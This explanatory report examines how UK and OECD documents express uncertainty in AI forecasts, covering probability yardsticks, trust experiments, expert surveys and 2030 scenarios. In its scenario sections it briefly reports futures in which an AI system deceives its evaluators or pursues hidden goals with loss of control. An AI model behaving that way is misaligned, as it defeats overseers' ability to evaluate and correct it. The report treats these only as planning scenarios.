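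Vaguely defined events cause a separate problem. The Illinois volunteers gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a sea-level rise of four metres. The sentences differed in other ways too, but Budescu and colleagues sensibly advise authors to define an event before attaching a probability to it. In an AI report, defining the event "AI agents will be able to do a week's work" would require at least a success rate and a type of task.

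### Whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust

Officials may worry that admitting uncertainty will make readers trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment with 1,531 BBC News website readers.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a figure for unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only the figure and some also saw a numerical range. Others read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the figure was 4.52 when it stood alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant.

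Across the four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations, and the sentence lowered it by 0.55. The range hardly affected trust in the figure's source, while the sentence lowered it by 0.21 standard deviations. On the BBC site, adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made readers see the rate as more uncertain without reducing their trust in it or in the statisticians. In the online experiments, people did not notice any uncertainty when the writer only added "estimated" or "around".

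These experiments did not test terms from a probability yardstick, such as "likely", so they do not show that using a yardstick reduces trust. They do suggest that a report should avoid writing "these projections are uncertain" without saying more.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found a similar but weaker pattern among 10,519 people in 12 countries. The study used a figure for how many older people with COVID-19 needed hospital care. Giving a range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and saying only that the figure was uncertain lowered it by 0.26.

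Their second study, of 2,309 people in the UK, is the closest to an AI projection because half of the participants read a forecast. The forecast was about 591 COVID-19 deaths a day in the following week, and some people also saw a range of 371 to 1,081. Adding ranges did not reduce trust. But the forecast's range also did not make it seem less certain, even though the upper end was almost three times the lower end. On a seven-point scale of uncertainty, people who saw the range rated the forecast 3.94, and those who did not rated it 3.99. Ranges may preserve trust partly because readers take little notice of them.

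van der Bles and colleagues found something similar when they halved and doubled the width of a range, which made no significant difference to how uncertain the figure seemed. A writer with a tenfold range should therefore point out in words that it is wide.

*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the studies showed no effect. The kind of uncertainty may matter, however. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations, while reporting disagreement among experts had a small negative effect of 0.12. Neither effect is large enough to justify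 leaving the uncertainty out.

### Charts and confidence labels

Error bars contain the same information as a printed range, but some readers struggle with them. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes small focus groups in which women looked at a graph of how much breast cancer screening reduces deaths. Women with more education generally wanted to see the confidence interval, but it confused women with less education and lowered their trust in the information.

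Charts of exponential trends are even harder to read because they usually have a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiples. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 goes from 170 to 729 minutes, with an estimate of 320. On a logarithmic axis, the upper part of the error bar is only about 30% longer than the lower part, but in minutes it is 2.7 times as long. A reader who judges by eye will underestimate how far the true horizon could be above the estimate. Printing the end values on the chart solves this.

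Confidence ratings can also mislead. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* tested temperature forecasts shown as charts, with and without a rating of the forecaster's confidence. In one experiment, between 32% and 41% of participants took more risk when they saw a low rating than when they saw none, although a low rating should make people more cautious. The explanatory statement that British analysts attach to their ratings might help, but the experiment did not test one.

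### What public samples can show about ministers

None of these experiments tested ministers or used an AI forecast. Ministers probably misread probability words too, because the misreading appeared in every sample of the international study, and the Illinois researchers found no consistent link with age, sex or attitudes to climate change. But the error could be smaller in government than among the public. Some officials read yardstick terms every week and may have learned the definitions, and a minister can ask an analyst what "likely" means.

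The trust results are harder to apply to ministers. Members of the public rated strangers after reading a few sentences, whereas ministers know their advisers and may remember which of the advisers' forecasts failed. The trust experiments also measured opinions rather than decisions, so they cannot show whether a minister who reads "55–75%" would fund a different programme from one who reads "likely". The audience for a published AI report includes the public, though, and the results apply directly to those readers.

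### A worked example: the cyber threat to 2027

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on cyber threats, applied the yardstick to AI in its May 2025 report *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. The NCSC presents the yardstick near the start and promises to use it "every time we make an assessment, judgement, or prediction". The report uses six of the seven terms, all except "highly unlikely".

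| Term | Range | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 95% to just under 100% | AI will keep making parts of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | AI will help skilled attackers to find and exploit unknown software flaws |
| Likely | 55–75% | There will be technical surprises |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag or do not change |
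| Unlikely | 25–35% | Someone will develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 |
| Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% | Everyone will have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 |

This is far more informative than a list of things that "could" happen. The NCSC commits itself to claims that readers can check later, and gives some of them low probabilities. But several claims about the future have no yardstick term:

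- In the near term, only highly capable states will be able to use the full potential of AI in advanced operations.
- Skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop".
- AI-enabled tools offered as a service will improve the abilities of novice criminals, from a low base.
- AI will help system owners and software developers to secure their systems.

The second claim conflicts with the sentence before it, which describes fully automated advanced attacks as "unlikely". On the yardstick, that means a 25–35% chance that attackers will not be needed at any stage of an attack. The consistent wording would be that skilled attackers will *probably* need to stay involved, a 65–75% chance. Quoting only the second sentence would wrongly suggest that the NCSC has ruled out full automation.

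The NCSC also writes that "there is a risk that" developers will put fast releases ahead of security. That phrase could mean almost any probability. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, which apply to intelligence assessments, require analysts to explain any probabilistic language that does not come from the yardstick.

The "realistic possibility" of 40% to just under 50% applies only if defences lag or do not change, and the NCSC gives no probability for that condition. If the condition had an even chance of holding, and critical systems would be safe if it did not, the overall chance would be 20% to just under 25%. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend assessing the cause and the effect separately in such cases.

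The assessment gives no confidence ratings. It uses "almost certain" or "almost certainly" 19 times, including in five of the six key judgements, and readers cannot tell which of these rest on observed attacks and which on expectations about future models. The text also has no numbers beside the terms, so readers have to remember the yardstick or look back at it, which is the arrangement that helped the Illinois volunteers least.

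### Whether numbers give false precision

The UK government prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. This objection is stronger for AI trends, where changing the fitting period can halve the estimated doubling time. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes a "congruence principle", under which the precision of an estimate should reflect how uncertain the outcome is, and someone who gives an exact prediction of something that cannot be calculated loses credibility.

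An analyst who writes "likely" on the UK yardstick has already judged the probability to be between 55% and 75%. Printing that range shows readers the judgement without making it any more precise. If the range is left out, readers may supply their own numbers, and a quarter of the Illinois volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Words that aren't tied to a scale are even vaguer. "AI systems could complete tasks of several days by 2030" is compatible with a probability of 5% or 90%, so no outcome can show that the writer was wrong.

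The congruence principle therefore supports using ranges rather than single figures. Writers can also fit the range to the evidence. Budescu and colleagues suggest printing "likely (66%–85%)" for one finding and "likely (80%–90%)" for another with better support. When their volunteers were shown narrower ranges, they gave narrower ranges themselves.

The objection does hold when experts disagree about the trend itself. If half a panel puts the chance of continued growth at 10% and the other half at 80%, the average of 45% represents nobody's view. Replacing it with "realistic possibility" does not help, since that term stands for almost the same number. The IPCC guidance likewise tells authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. It suggests asking all the authors to write down their own estimates before they discuss them, because groups tend to converge on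 one view and become overconfident in it. If the estimates are as far apart as 10% and 80%, the report can give the conditional range and both views:

> If the trend of 2019–2025 continues, the 80% time horizon will be between 98 and 1,020 hours in December 2030. Half the authors put the chance that the trend will continue at about 10%, because they expect shortages of chips and electricity. The other half put it at about 80%, because they expect investment and better algorithms to overcome those shortages.

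## Writing projections into a report: the UK discussion paper of 2023

The UK government's discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, *Frontier AI*, has one short chapter on how AI might improve. It starts with past growth rates, projects rapid progress for several more years and then discusses human-level AI. The text is for non-specialists, so most of the evidence is in the chapter's 35 footnotes, and some of the uncertainty appears only in the works they cite.

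### Past growth rates

The chapter gives three figures for past growth. The compute used in training grew 55 million-fold in a decade, better algorithms "roughly halved" compute requirements each year, and training datasets grew by over 50% a year. None has a range in the text or in the footnotes.

A footnote attributes the growth in compute to spending, which tripled each year, and to the price of a given amount of compute, which fell by about 30% a year. Together those rates give 4.3-fold annual growth, or about 2 million-fold in ten years rather than the 55 million-fold. Growth may have been faster early in the decade. The starting point also matters, because the comparison begins with systems that single researchers trained for a few pounds. Extending the 55 million-fold trend to 2030 would give a projection of about ten times as much compute as extending the footnote's rates.

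The figure for algorithms has two published sources. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier of 2012, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a statistical model to results on ImageNet, the image collection also used for AlexNet, and estimated a halving time of nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. The government's 12 months is a fair middle value, but the discussion paper leaves out the interval, which hides a very large uncertainty.

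| Estimate | Halving time | Efficiency gain in one year | Efficiency gain in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu, slow end | 25 months | 1.4-fold | 5-fold |
| Hernandez and Brown | 16 months | 1.7-fold | 13-fold |
| UK government | 12 months | 2-fold | 32-fold |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, central | 9 months | 2.5-fold | 100-fold |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, fast end | 4 months | 8-fold | 33,000-fold |

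*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* more recently estimated a rate of about sixfold a year, which is three times the government's rate but inside Erdil and Besiroglu's interval. Their interval applies to image classification, not language models, but printing it would still have warned readers in 2023 that the true rate could be far from a halving each year.

For language models, the footnote cites only "a forthcoming analysis" by Epoch, which readers could not check. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, probably that analysis, came out in March 2024 and noted that few studies of the subject existed. It reviews research on how much practice AI systems need to learn a task, which found that efficiency doubled every 5 to 18 months, depending on the domain and the standard of performance. A rate from image classification is therefore weak evidence about language models.

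The words "roughly" and "research suggests" express some doubt, but "roughly" is probably as easy to overlook as "estimated" and "around" were in the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues.

### Scaling laws and new abilities

The chapter is more careful about scaling laws. It states that the trend has held over many orders of magnitude and warns in the same sentence that it is "uncertain how long this trend will continue".

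The government also notes that scaling laws do not predict which new abilities a larger model will gain. It mentions reports of abilities that appeared suddenly as models grew, and adds that researchers dispute what these examples mean. It gives no probability that such abilities will appear, which fits the IPCC guidance on poorly understood processes.

### "Likely to continue for several years"

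The chapter's main projection appears in a heading, "Rapid AI progress is likely to continue for several years". The main paper has no probability scale, so "likely" could mean anything from slightly better than even to nearly certain. Both annexes published the same day include the UK probability yardstick, but the government does not state whether the main paper follows it. The paper's conclusion repeats the projection with "will" in place of "likely".

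The annexes contain similar claims. Annex A, by the Government Office for Science, covers future risks. Annex B, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, draws partly on intelligence assessments.

| Document | Claim | Probability on the yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Main paper | Rapid progress is "likely" to continue for several years | 55–75%, if the yardstick applies |
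| Annex A | It is "almost certain" that frontier models will become more capable over the next few years, if developers still have the data, compute, funding and skills | 95–100% |
| Annex B | The pace of development is "unlikely" to slow in the period to 2025 | 25–35% for a slowdown, so 65–75% against |

Annex A's claim is the least likely to be wrong, because even slow progress would make it true and its condition rules out the most obvious ways it could fail. The main paper's claim requires progress to stay rapid and has no condition. It is also harder to test, because neither "rapid" nor "several years" is defined.

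The main paper and Annex B do not contradict each other, but readers need a definition of "rapid" to see how they fit together. Annex B looks about 18 months ahead. If the chance of avoiding a slowdown were 70% in every 18-month period, and the periods were independent, the chance of avoiding one for six years would be 24%. But the periods are not really independent, and progress can slow down and still be rapid.

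The government supports the projection by arguing that progress has several sources: better algorithms, more spending on compute, better hardware and improvements to models after training. Each can contribute independently, so a problem with one "is unlikely to stop progress in AI as a whole".

The paper's growth rates allow a rough test of this. Each year, spending tripled, a given sum bought about 1.4 times as much compute, and better algorithms doubled what developers could do with the same compute. Together, these increased effective compute (compute adjusted for algorithmic progress) about 8.6-fold a year. At that pace, effective compute grows tenfold in 13 months, but if spending stopped rising, it would take 26 months. The argument is therefore good evidence that progress would continue, but weaker evidence that it would stay rapid, because half the growth comes from spending.

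The sources of progress also depend on one another. Developers pay for chips, researchers and experiments with the same investors' money, so a loss of investor confidence would affect all three. In the UK government's Annex A, GO-Science suggests that any one of four events could make the current approach falter: a shortage of compute, a plateau in the scaling laws, a shortage of high-quality data, or disappointing adoption. If each had an independent 10% chance, there would be a 34% chance of at least one. GO-Science was writing about the strategy of scaling up current systems, not all AI progress, but the main paper would have been more informative if it had included these four events.

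The projection has held up so far. Three years later, Bengio and colleagues still reported fivefold annual growth in training compute, and METR's time horizons were doubling faster than before. Some of the progress came from letting finished models compute for longer. The chapter did not project this, but it came close when it listed better prompts, such as asking a model to think step by step, among the cheap improvements available after training. The gains from longer computation support the government's argument that progress does not depend on a single source. One successful projection does not show that "likely" was the right word, because it is compatible with a probability of 60% or 95%.

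### The limits after 2030

The chapter puts an end date on its projection. It says that keeping up the growth in compute and data past 2030 "is likely to require new approaches", because developers would have to spend hundreds of billions of pounds on a single training run and find enough high-quality data beyond what is readily available on the internet. More efficient algorithms might reduce the need for compute. Because the chapter gives these reasons, officials can check each year whether the limits are getting closer.

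The cost of "hundreds of billions of pounds" comes from a short extrapolation in a footnote. The compute for GPT-4 reportedly cost $50 million, and spending was tripling each year. The footnote gives the cost after seven more years as $150 billion, but the correct figure is $109 billion, or about £90 billion at the exchange rate of the time, because seven triplings multiply the cost by 2,187. Neither dollar figure amounts to hundreds of billions of pounds.

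The mistake makes little difference to the date, because at that growth rate the cost would pass £200 billion less than a year later. The growth rate matters much more. If spending doubled each year instead of tripling, a training run in 2030 would cost $6.4 billion and money might not be a limit. The footnote includes the condition "if that trend continues", but neither it nor the main text gives a result for a slower trend.

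The main paper treats data as a problem for the period after 2030, but Annex A reports an estimate that demand for high-quality language data would exceed supply by 2026, well within the "several years" of rapid progress. Both cite the same study, *Will we run out of data?* (2022).

The two dates can be reconciled. GO-Science points out that developers had yet to use a vast quantity of non-language data and were exploring synthetic data. A later version of *Will we run out of data?* describes research in which repeating text and adding computer code made up for the loss of as much as 75% of the text. If datasets grow by 50% a year, needing only a quarter of the text postpones a shortage by about three and a half years, from 2026 to around 2029. The main paper does not explain any of this. The later version also reports that in 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance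 that a lack of data would cause scaling to stagnate at 10%.

### Human-level AI by 2035

The passage on human-level AI cites some surveys in which the median respondent gave a greater than 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2035. But it also reports that "many, if not most, other researchers" do not expect AI to match human performance generally within twenty years, and do not agree that it is a concern.

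The greater than 10% chance comes from three surveys of people who had published at major machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first, from 2016, which asked about the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports the second, from 2019, which asked most participants about a lower standard of almost all economically relevant tasks. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reports the third.

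| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061, or 2058 when Zhang and colleagues re-analysed it |
| 2019 | 296 | 20% | 2060 |
| 2022 | 734 | 17% | 2059 |

The government's paper leaves out the dates in the last column, which change the meaning of the passage. A researcher who gives human-level AI a 50% chance by 2060 does not expect it within twenty years of 2023. The typical respondent thought that human-level AI was possible by 2035 but would probably take much longer. The surveys that the government cites for the 10% figure are therefore also good evidence for the sceptical view, which the paper attributes to "other researchers".

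The government warns that critics have questioned the surveys, and it gives the response rates in a footnote. Checks in the first two surveys for signs that respondents were unusual found no serious bias. However, Zhang and colleagues' 20% response rate counts everyone who responded. After they excluded unusable answers, mostly from people who had skipped the forecasting questions, their forecasts came from 11% of the researchers they had contacted.

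The wording of the questions may matter more than the response rate. Zhang and colleagues asked some people for the year in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and others for the chance after a set number of years. Those asked for a year gave timelines 57% shorter than the others did. Grace notes that the 2059 date excludes answers to a similar question about the full automation of labour, which had produced much later dates in 2016.

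The government cites two works for what "many, if not most" researchers think, and neither supports the twenty-year figure. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, surveyed 327 active researchers in natural language processing, which is the study of how computers handle human language. They did not ask when human-level AI would arrive. Their results also complicate the claim that most researchers are unconcerned:

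- 58% agreed that understanding artificial general intelligence (AGI), with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for their field.
- 57% agreed that recent work was a significant step towards AGI.
- 36% found it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some others rejected the statement only because "all-out nuclear war" seemed too strong.
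- 17% agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field.

The low support for scaling suggests that most respondents thought human-level AI would need new ideas, but it doesn't show when they expected it to arrive. The survey also shows why a phrase such as "most researchers" needs a supporting count. Respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree with the statement on scaling, which was 30 percentage points too high.

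The other work is *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, an essay in Scientific American by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Marcus argues that human-level AI is "likely decades away" because AI systems are unreliable and cope badly with unfamiliar situations. The essay is one person's reasoned opinion. It is poor evidence of what most researchers think, because Marcus complains that a large part of the AI research community does not see the need for more basic research.

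The government also writes that forecasts based on computing costs and research inputs "sometimes" put the chance above 10% by 2035. That wording is accurate, because the source, Karnofsky's *AI Timelines*, summarises one model that gives more than 10% by 2036 and another that gives 8%. However, both models concern "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, rather than human-level AI as the surveys defined it. Karnofsky discloses that he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, the funder that produced many of the underlying reports. The government's paper does not mention this connection or his statement that no robust expert consensus supports a 10% chance by 2036.

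The surveys alone would have been enough for a clearer passage:

In surveys of machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2019 and 2022, the typical forecast gave human-level AI a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 50% chance by about 2060. Only about a fifth of the researchers contacted replied, and differently worded questions produced much later dates.

Annex A of the discussion paper reports survey estimates, ranging from 2040 to 2068, of when the chance of human-level AI reaches 50%. The experts GO-Science consulted gave dates for an initial AGI from 2025 to 2070, and their answers also included "never". A note explains that these experts are not a representative sample, so the range shows how widely opinions differ but not how common each one is.

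GO-Science also explains the disagreement. Some of its experts thought that more compute and data would be enough with existing designs. Others thought that scaling has limits and that developers would need significant advances in design, algorithms and hardware. This explanation helps officials more than the range of dates, because they can look for evidence that scaling is reaching its limits.

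The two documents differ most in how they treat the companies' claims. The main paper reports without comment that several leading developers believe they may succeed this decade. Annex A warns that many people who claim AGI is imminent have a commercial interest in it, and that independent experts generally cannot inspect the models. The annex considers it "highly likely" that the need to attract investment and users influences what industry figures say, in public and in private. These people may still be right, but a reader should know about the incentive before giving their dates the same weight as a survey.

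### Two other ways to handle the uncertainty

After speaking to more than 50 experts between April and September 2023, GO-Science called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" in Annex A of its discussion paper. Forecasts rely on assumptions about the future, often draw on a narrow pool of experts, and frequently overestimate or underestimate technological progress. They may also leave out changes in the law, public acceptance of the technology and the effects of combining several AI systems. GO-Science also criticised expert surveys for small samples, poor design and selection bias.

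Most of these criticisms apply to the main paper's projections, which are about what developers can build and contain little about law or public attitudes. The criticisms are a good reason to state what a forecast covers, but not to avoid numbers altogether, since people relying on unaided judgement also overestimate and underestimate progress. GO-Science recommends combining forecasts with qualitative insight, and Annex A adds five scenarios for 2030.

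Annex B forecasts only to 2025 because progress was fast, there was no agreed way to compare models, and the technology had so many uses that its effects were hard to assess. Within that period, it makes claims that readers could soon check. Open-source models were "highly unlikely" to be more capable than the leading commercial ones by 2025, it says, and generative AI was "unlikely" to fully automate computer hacking by then. The annex also says that larger and better language models would "almost certainly" appear, but that it was "unclear" how far these would improve practical applications.

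Because its horizon is short, Annex B leaves out much of what a government needs for long-term planning. On AGI, it says only that experts disagree about whether generative AI is a step towards it. Annex B also lapses occasionally, as when it says that synthetic media "could comprise a large proportion of online content" by 2026, a date beyond its horizon, without giving a probability.

Annex B attaches a probability to developments that no one has modelled: "additional threats will almost certainly emerge that have not been anticipated". This gives planners a reason to keep some money and staff in reserve, although it doesn't identify what they should prepare for. The main paper's nearest equivalent, that unexpected new capabilities "may also emerge", is much weaker.

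### The review panel

Eight outside experts reviewed the main paper: Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano, Sara Hooker, Arvind Narayanan, William Isaac, Irene Solaiman, Alexander Babuta and John McDermid. Their views on AI vary widely. Bengio and Christiano have warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, while Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, is known for challenging exaggerated claims about it.

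The UK government's publication page for the paper describes the eight reviewers on the panel as "leading minds" but does not explain how much influence they had. The disclaimer that they "only provided comments for consideration" appears in the paper's acknowledgements. Someone who reads only the publication page could easily assume that all eight endorsed the projections.

Annex A has a similar disclaimer and a much longer list of contributors. Seven of them worked at Google DeepMind, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. The annex attributes some opinions to groups, such as the view of several people at frontier laboratories that some form of AGI was possible within 5 to 10 years. Readers can therefore connect that estimate with the annex's warning about commercial interests. The main paper attributes no opinions to its reviewers.

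The panel's differing views might explain why the chapter so often follows a claim with an opposing one, but this cannot be confirmed because the publication page has only the finished documents, without drafts or reviewers' comments. Readers cannot tell which caveats the reviewers asked for, which ones officials had already written, or whether officials rejected any. The $150 billion miscalculation remained after the review, but the documents do not show whether the panel ever saw the footnote containing it.

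## Using scenarios when probabilities are disputed

Officials have to plan even when experts disagree sharply about whether a trend will continue. They can use scenarios to check whether their policies would work in each of several futures, without waiting for the experts to agree. A national risk register instead scores a single reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk.

### How the UK built its first five scenarios

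In Annex A of its 2023 discussion paper, the UK government published five scenarios for AI in 2030. GO-Science, which wrote them, began with five "critical uncertainties", factors that experts considered both important and hard to predict:

- how capable AI becomes
- who owns it, who can use it, and how far shortages of chips and data hold it back
- how safe it is
- how widely people and businesses use it
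- how far countries cooperate

GO-Science combined expert workshops with general morphological analysis, in which analysts list the values each variable can take and keep only the combinations that fit together. It later explained that it chose two extreme but plausible outcomes for each of five uncertainties, which gives 32 combinations. It then tested each outcome against every other and discarded the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts voted for the five they thought most varied and informative.

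A single judgement can have a large effect on the result. Five uncertainties with two possible outcomes each give 32 combinations. They also form ten pairs, each with four pairings of outcomes, so there are 40 pairings to test. If experts decide, for example, that people would not leave very capable AI largely unused, they remove eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three uncertainties can still take two values each. The rejected pairing may be unlikely rather than impossible, so the method relies on judgements about probability even though it assigns no explicit probabilities.

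| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | Open-source developers combine existing systems into highly capable agents | Accidents, cyber-attacks and attempts to make bioweapons |
| AI disrupts the workforce | Narrow but capable systems automate work in some sectors | Unemployment, inequality and a public backlash |
| AI "Wild West" | Many companies and countries offer moderately capable systems | Fraud, impersonation and theft of trade secrets |
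| Advanced AI on a knife edge | A company launches what it calls AGI, and the evidence seems to support it | Evaluators cannot tell whether the system is deceiving them |
| AI disappoints | Systems are only slightly better than those of 2023 and still make mistakes | Investors leave and productivity stagnates |

GO-Science deliberately left largely benign futures out of its five scenarios. It wanted policymakers to test their own ideas against the scenarios, so it assumed no new government action. Most of the experts it consulted thought that the risks could not be fully mitigated without such action. GO-Science adds that a more positive future is not implausible. Leaving out benign futures makes sense for testing policies, but it means that the scenarios cannot show what experts expect, and five troubled futures are not evidence that experts are pessimistic.

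The fuller *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, or Annex C, kept the same five futures and scored them on the uncertainties. For example, "AI disappoints" scored 1 for access and 2 for use, and "knife edge" scored 4 for safety. Annex A had said this report would follow "shortly", but by the time it came out, developers had introduced reasoning models, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a system trained at a fraction of its Western competitors' costs.

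### The 2026 update and its use as a shared baseline

GO-Science replaced the scenarios in June 2026, working with AISI and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It made job losses a sixth uncertainty, separate from how widely people use AI, and scored each scenario from 1 to 5. For access, a higher score means that more companies and countries compete at the frontier and more people can use the best systems.

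| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A capability score of 1 means that progress has slowed by 2030. A score of 3 means that it has continued and AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks. A score of 5 means that it has accelerated and AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

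The bottom of the capability range has risen much further than the top since 2023. In the 2023 scenario "AI disappoints", the systems of 2030 struggled with complex reasoning and usually needed close human oversight. In the new scenario "Slow Burn", they write nearly all code and complete software tasks that would take a skilled person days. At the top of the 2023 range, the "knife edge" system could already do almost any cognitive task and was perhaps able to improve itself. The new "Take-Off" scenario goes further, with AI automating AI research and compressing decades of scientific breakthroughs into years. Capability scores cannot be compared between editions, because even a 1 in the new set means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026.

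GO-Science added the Augmented Growth scenario to balance risks with opportunities. In this scenario, the economy booms, most workers keep their jobs and AI is mostly secure. It is much closer to a benign future than anything in the 2023 set. GO-Science still says that the scenarios assume no intervention by the UK government, but Augmented Growth depends on the Five Eyes countries, which include the UK, agreeing on safety standards.

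The scenarios omit some important combinations. In every scenario where capability scores 3 or more, adoption scores at least 4. GO-Science acknowledges that laws, costs or organisational habits could keep adoption low even if AI is very capable, but none of its scenarios explores this. The omission matters because the UK was already in a somewhat similar position in 2026, when only about one in four firms used AI and fewer than a third of employees in those firms did.

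The set also has no future in which AI becomes extremely capable and stays reasonably safe. The 2023 set came closer, because its "knife edge" scenario left open whether the system was dangerous. GO-Science has merged that scenario with "Unpredictable advanced AI" to make Take-Off, in which the leading system definitely has hidden goals. A department that uses only these scenarios could conclude that rapid progress and loss of control always go together.

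GO-Science wants the scenarios to serve as a "shared baseline" for long-term planning across government. This should stop one department from assuming mass unemployment while another assumes a labour shortage. GO-Science suggests that departments choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that lead there, test a policy against all five scenarios, or ask how a sudden shock would change the scenarios.

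In the first published example, the Department of Health and Social Care treated high AI capability as a given and used only three of the baseline scenarios: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It argued that the question for health policy was how the UK would use advanced AI, not whether it would exist. Those scenarios are a demanding test of whether the health service could cope with rapid change. But they cannot show what would happen if the service cut staff or postponed recruitment because it expected AI that never became good enough, which Slow Burn and Open Frontier would have tested.

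### The OECD's four rates of progress

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) varies only the rate of technical progress, whereas GO-Science varied six things at once. It is a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, but does not represent the OECD's official views. It is based on a review of evidence up to October 2025, interviews with nine technical experts and extrapolation of past trends.

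The OECD rates AI on nine abilities, including language, problem solving, creativity and physical manipulation. Each rating goes up to 5, which is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. For each scenario, the table gives the range of scores and the 50% time horizon for software.

| Scenario | How it could happen | Scores in 2030 | Time horizon in mid-2030 | Historical analogue |
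|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Current methods reach fundamental limits, or investment collapses | 2–3 | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off around 1960 |
| Progress slows | The easy gains run out, and data, energy and money become harder to get | 2–4 | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Larger models keep improving, or new algorithms make up the difference | 3–4 | 24 days | Moore's law, the doubling of chips' computing power about every two years |
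| Progress accelerates | Scaling, breakthroughs and AI's own contribution to AI research add up | 4–5 | Over a month | Cost of DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 |

Hobbs and colleagues count a month as 43,830 minutes, so a day in the OECD's figures is 24 hours long. METR, whose data they use, measures working time, so 24 days means about 580 hours, or three and a half months of full-time work, and two days is more than a working week. Anyone comparing these figures with another projection should convert them to hours first.

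All four scenarios start from a horizon of 137 minutes for GPT-5. One passage gives 217 minutes, probably a misreading of 2 hours 17 minutes. If progress stalls, the horizon doubles once more and then stops growing. If progress continues, the horizon keeps doubling every seven months. If progress slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, and if it accelerates, each takes 10% less time than the last.

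Hobbs and colleagues call that 10% "relatively arbitrary", and the date depends heavily on it. If each doubling took 30% less time, AI would reach the accelerating scenario's level in 2027. At 3% it would get there in 2034, and with no acceleration in 2037. Policymakers cannot use this method to judge whether to expect human-level AI in 2030, because the authors chose the rate of acceleration to illustrate that outcome.

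The main scenarios assume that different abilities keep improving at their current relative rates. Each also has two variants that relax this assumption. In "Forgetful AI", for example, progress continues but systems still cannot learn reliably on the job. The variants are useful to departments that depend on one particular ability. A transport ministry, for instance, has more reason to worry about robots than about creative writing.

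Hobbs and colleagues set out evidence for and against each scenario. Progress might stall because the gains from larger models were already weaker than developers had hoped, and reasoning skills might not spread beyond mathematics and coding. But researchers will probably make at least some useful algorithmic advances within five years. Progress might continue because developers could plausibly keep scaling up training runs until 2030, reaching 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4.

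They conclude that the evidence is "insufficient to discount any of the scenarios". This test is easy to pass, because even a scenario with a 2% chance is hard to rule out. The historical analogues don't make it much stricter, because they show that each pattern has occurred in some technology but not how often. The aircraft example also involves a known physical barrier, the sharp rise in drag near the speed of sound, whereas a comparable limit for AI is only a conjecture.

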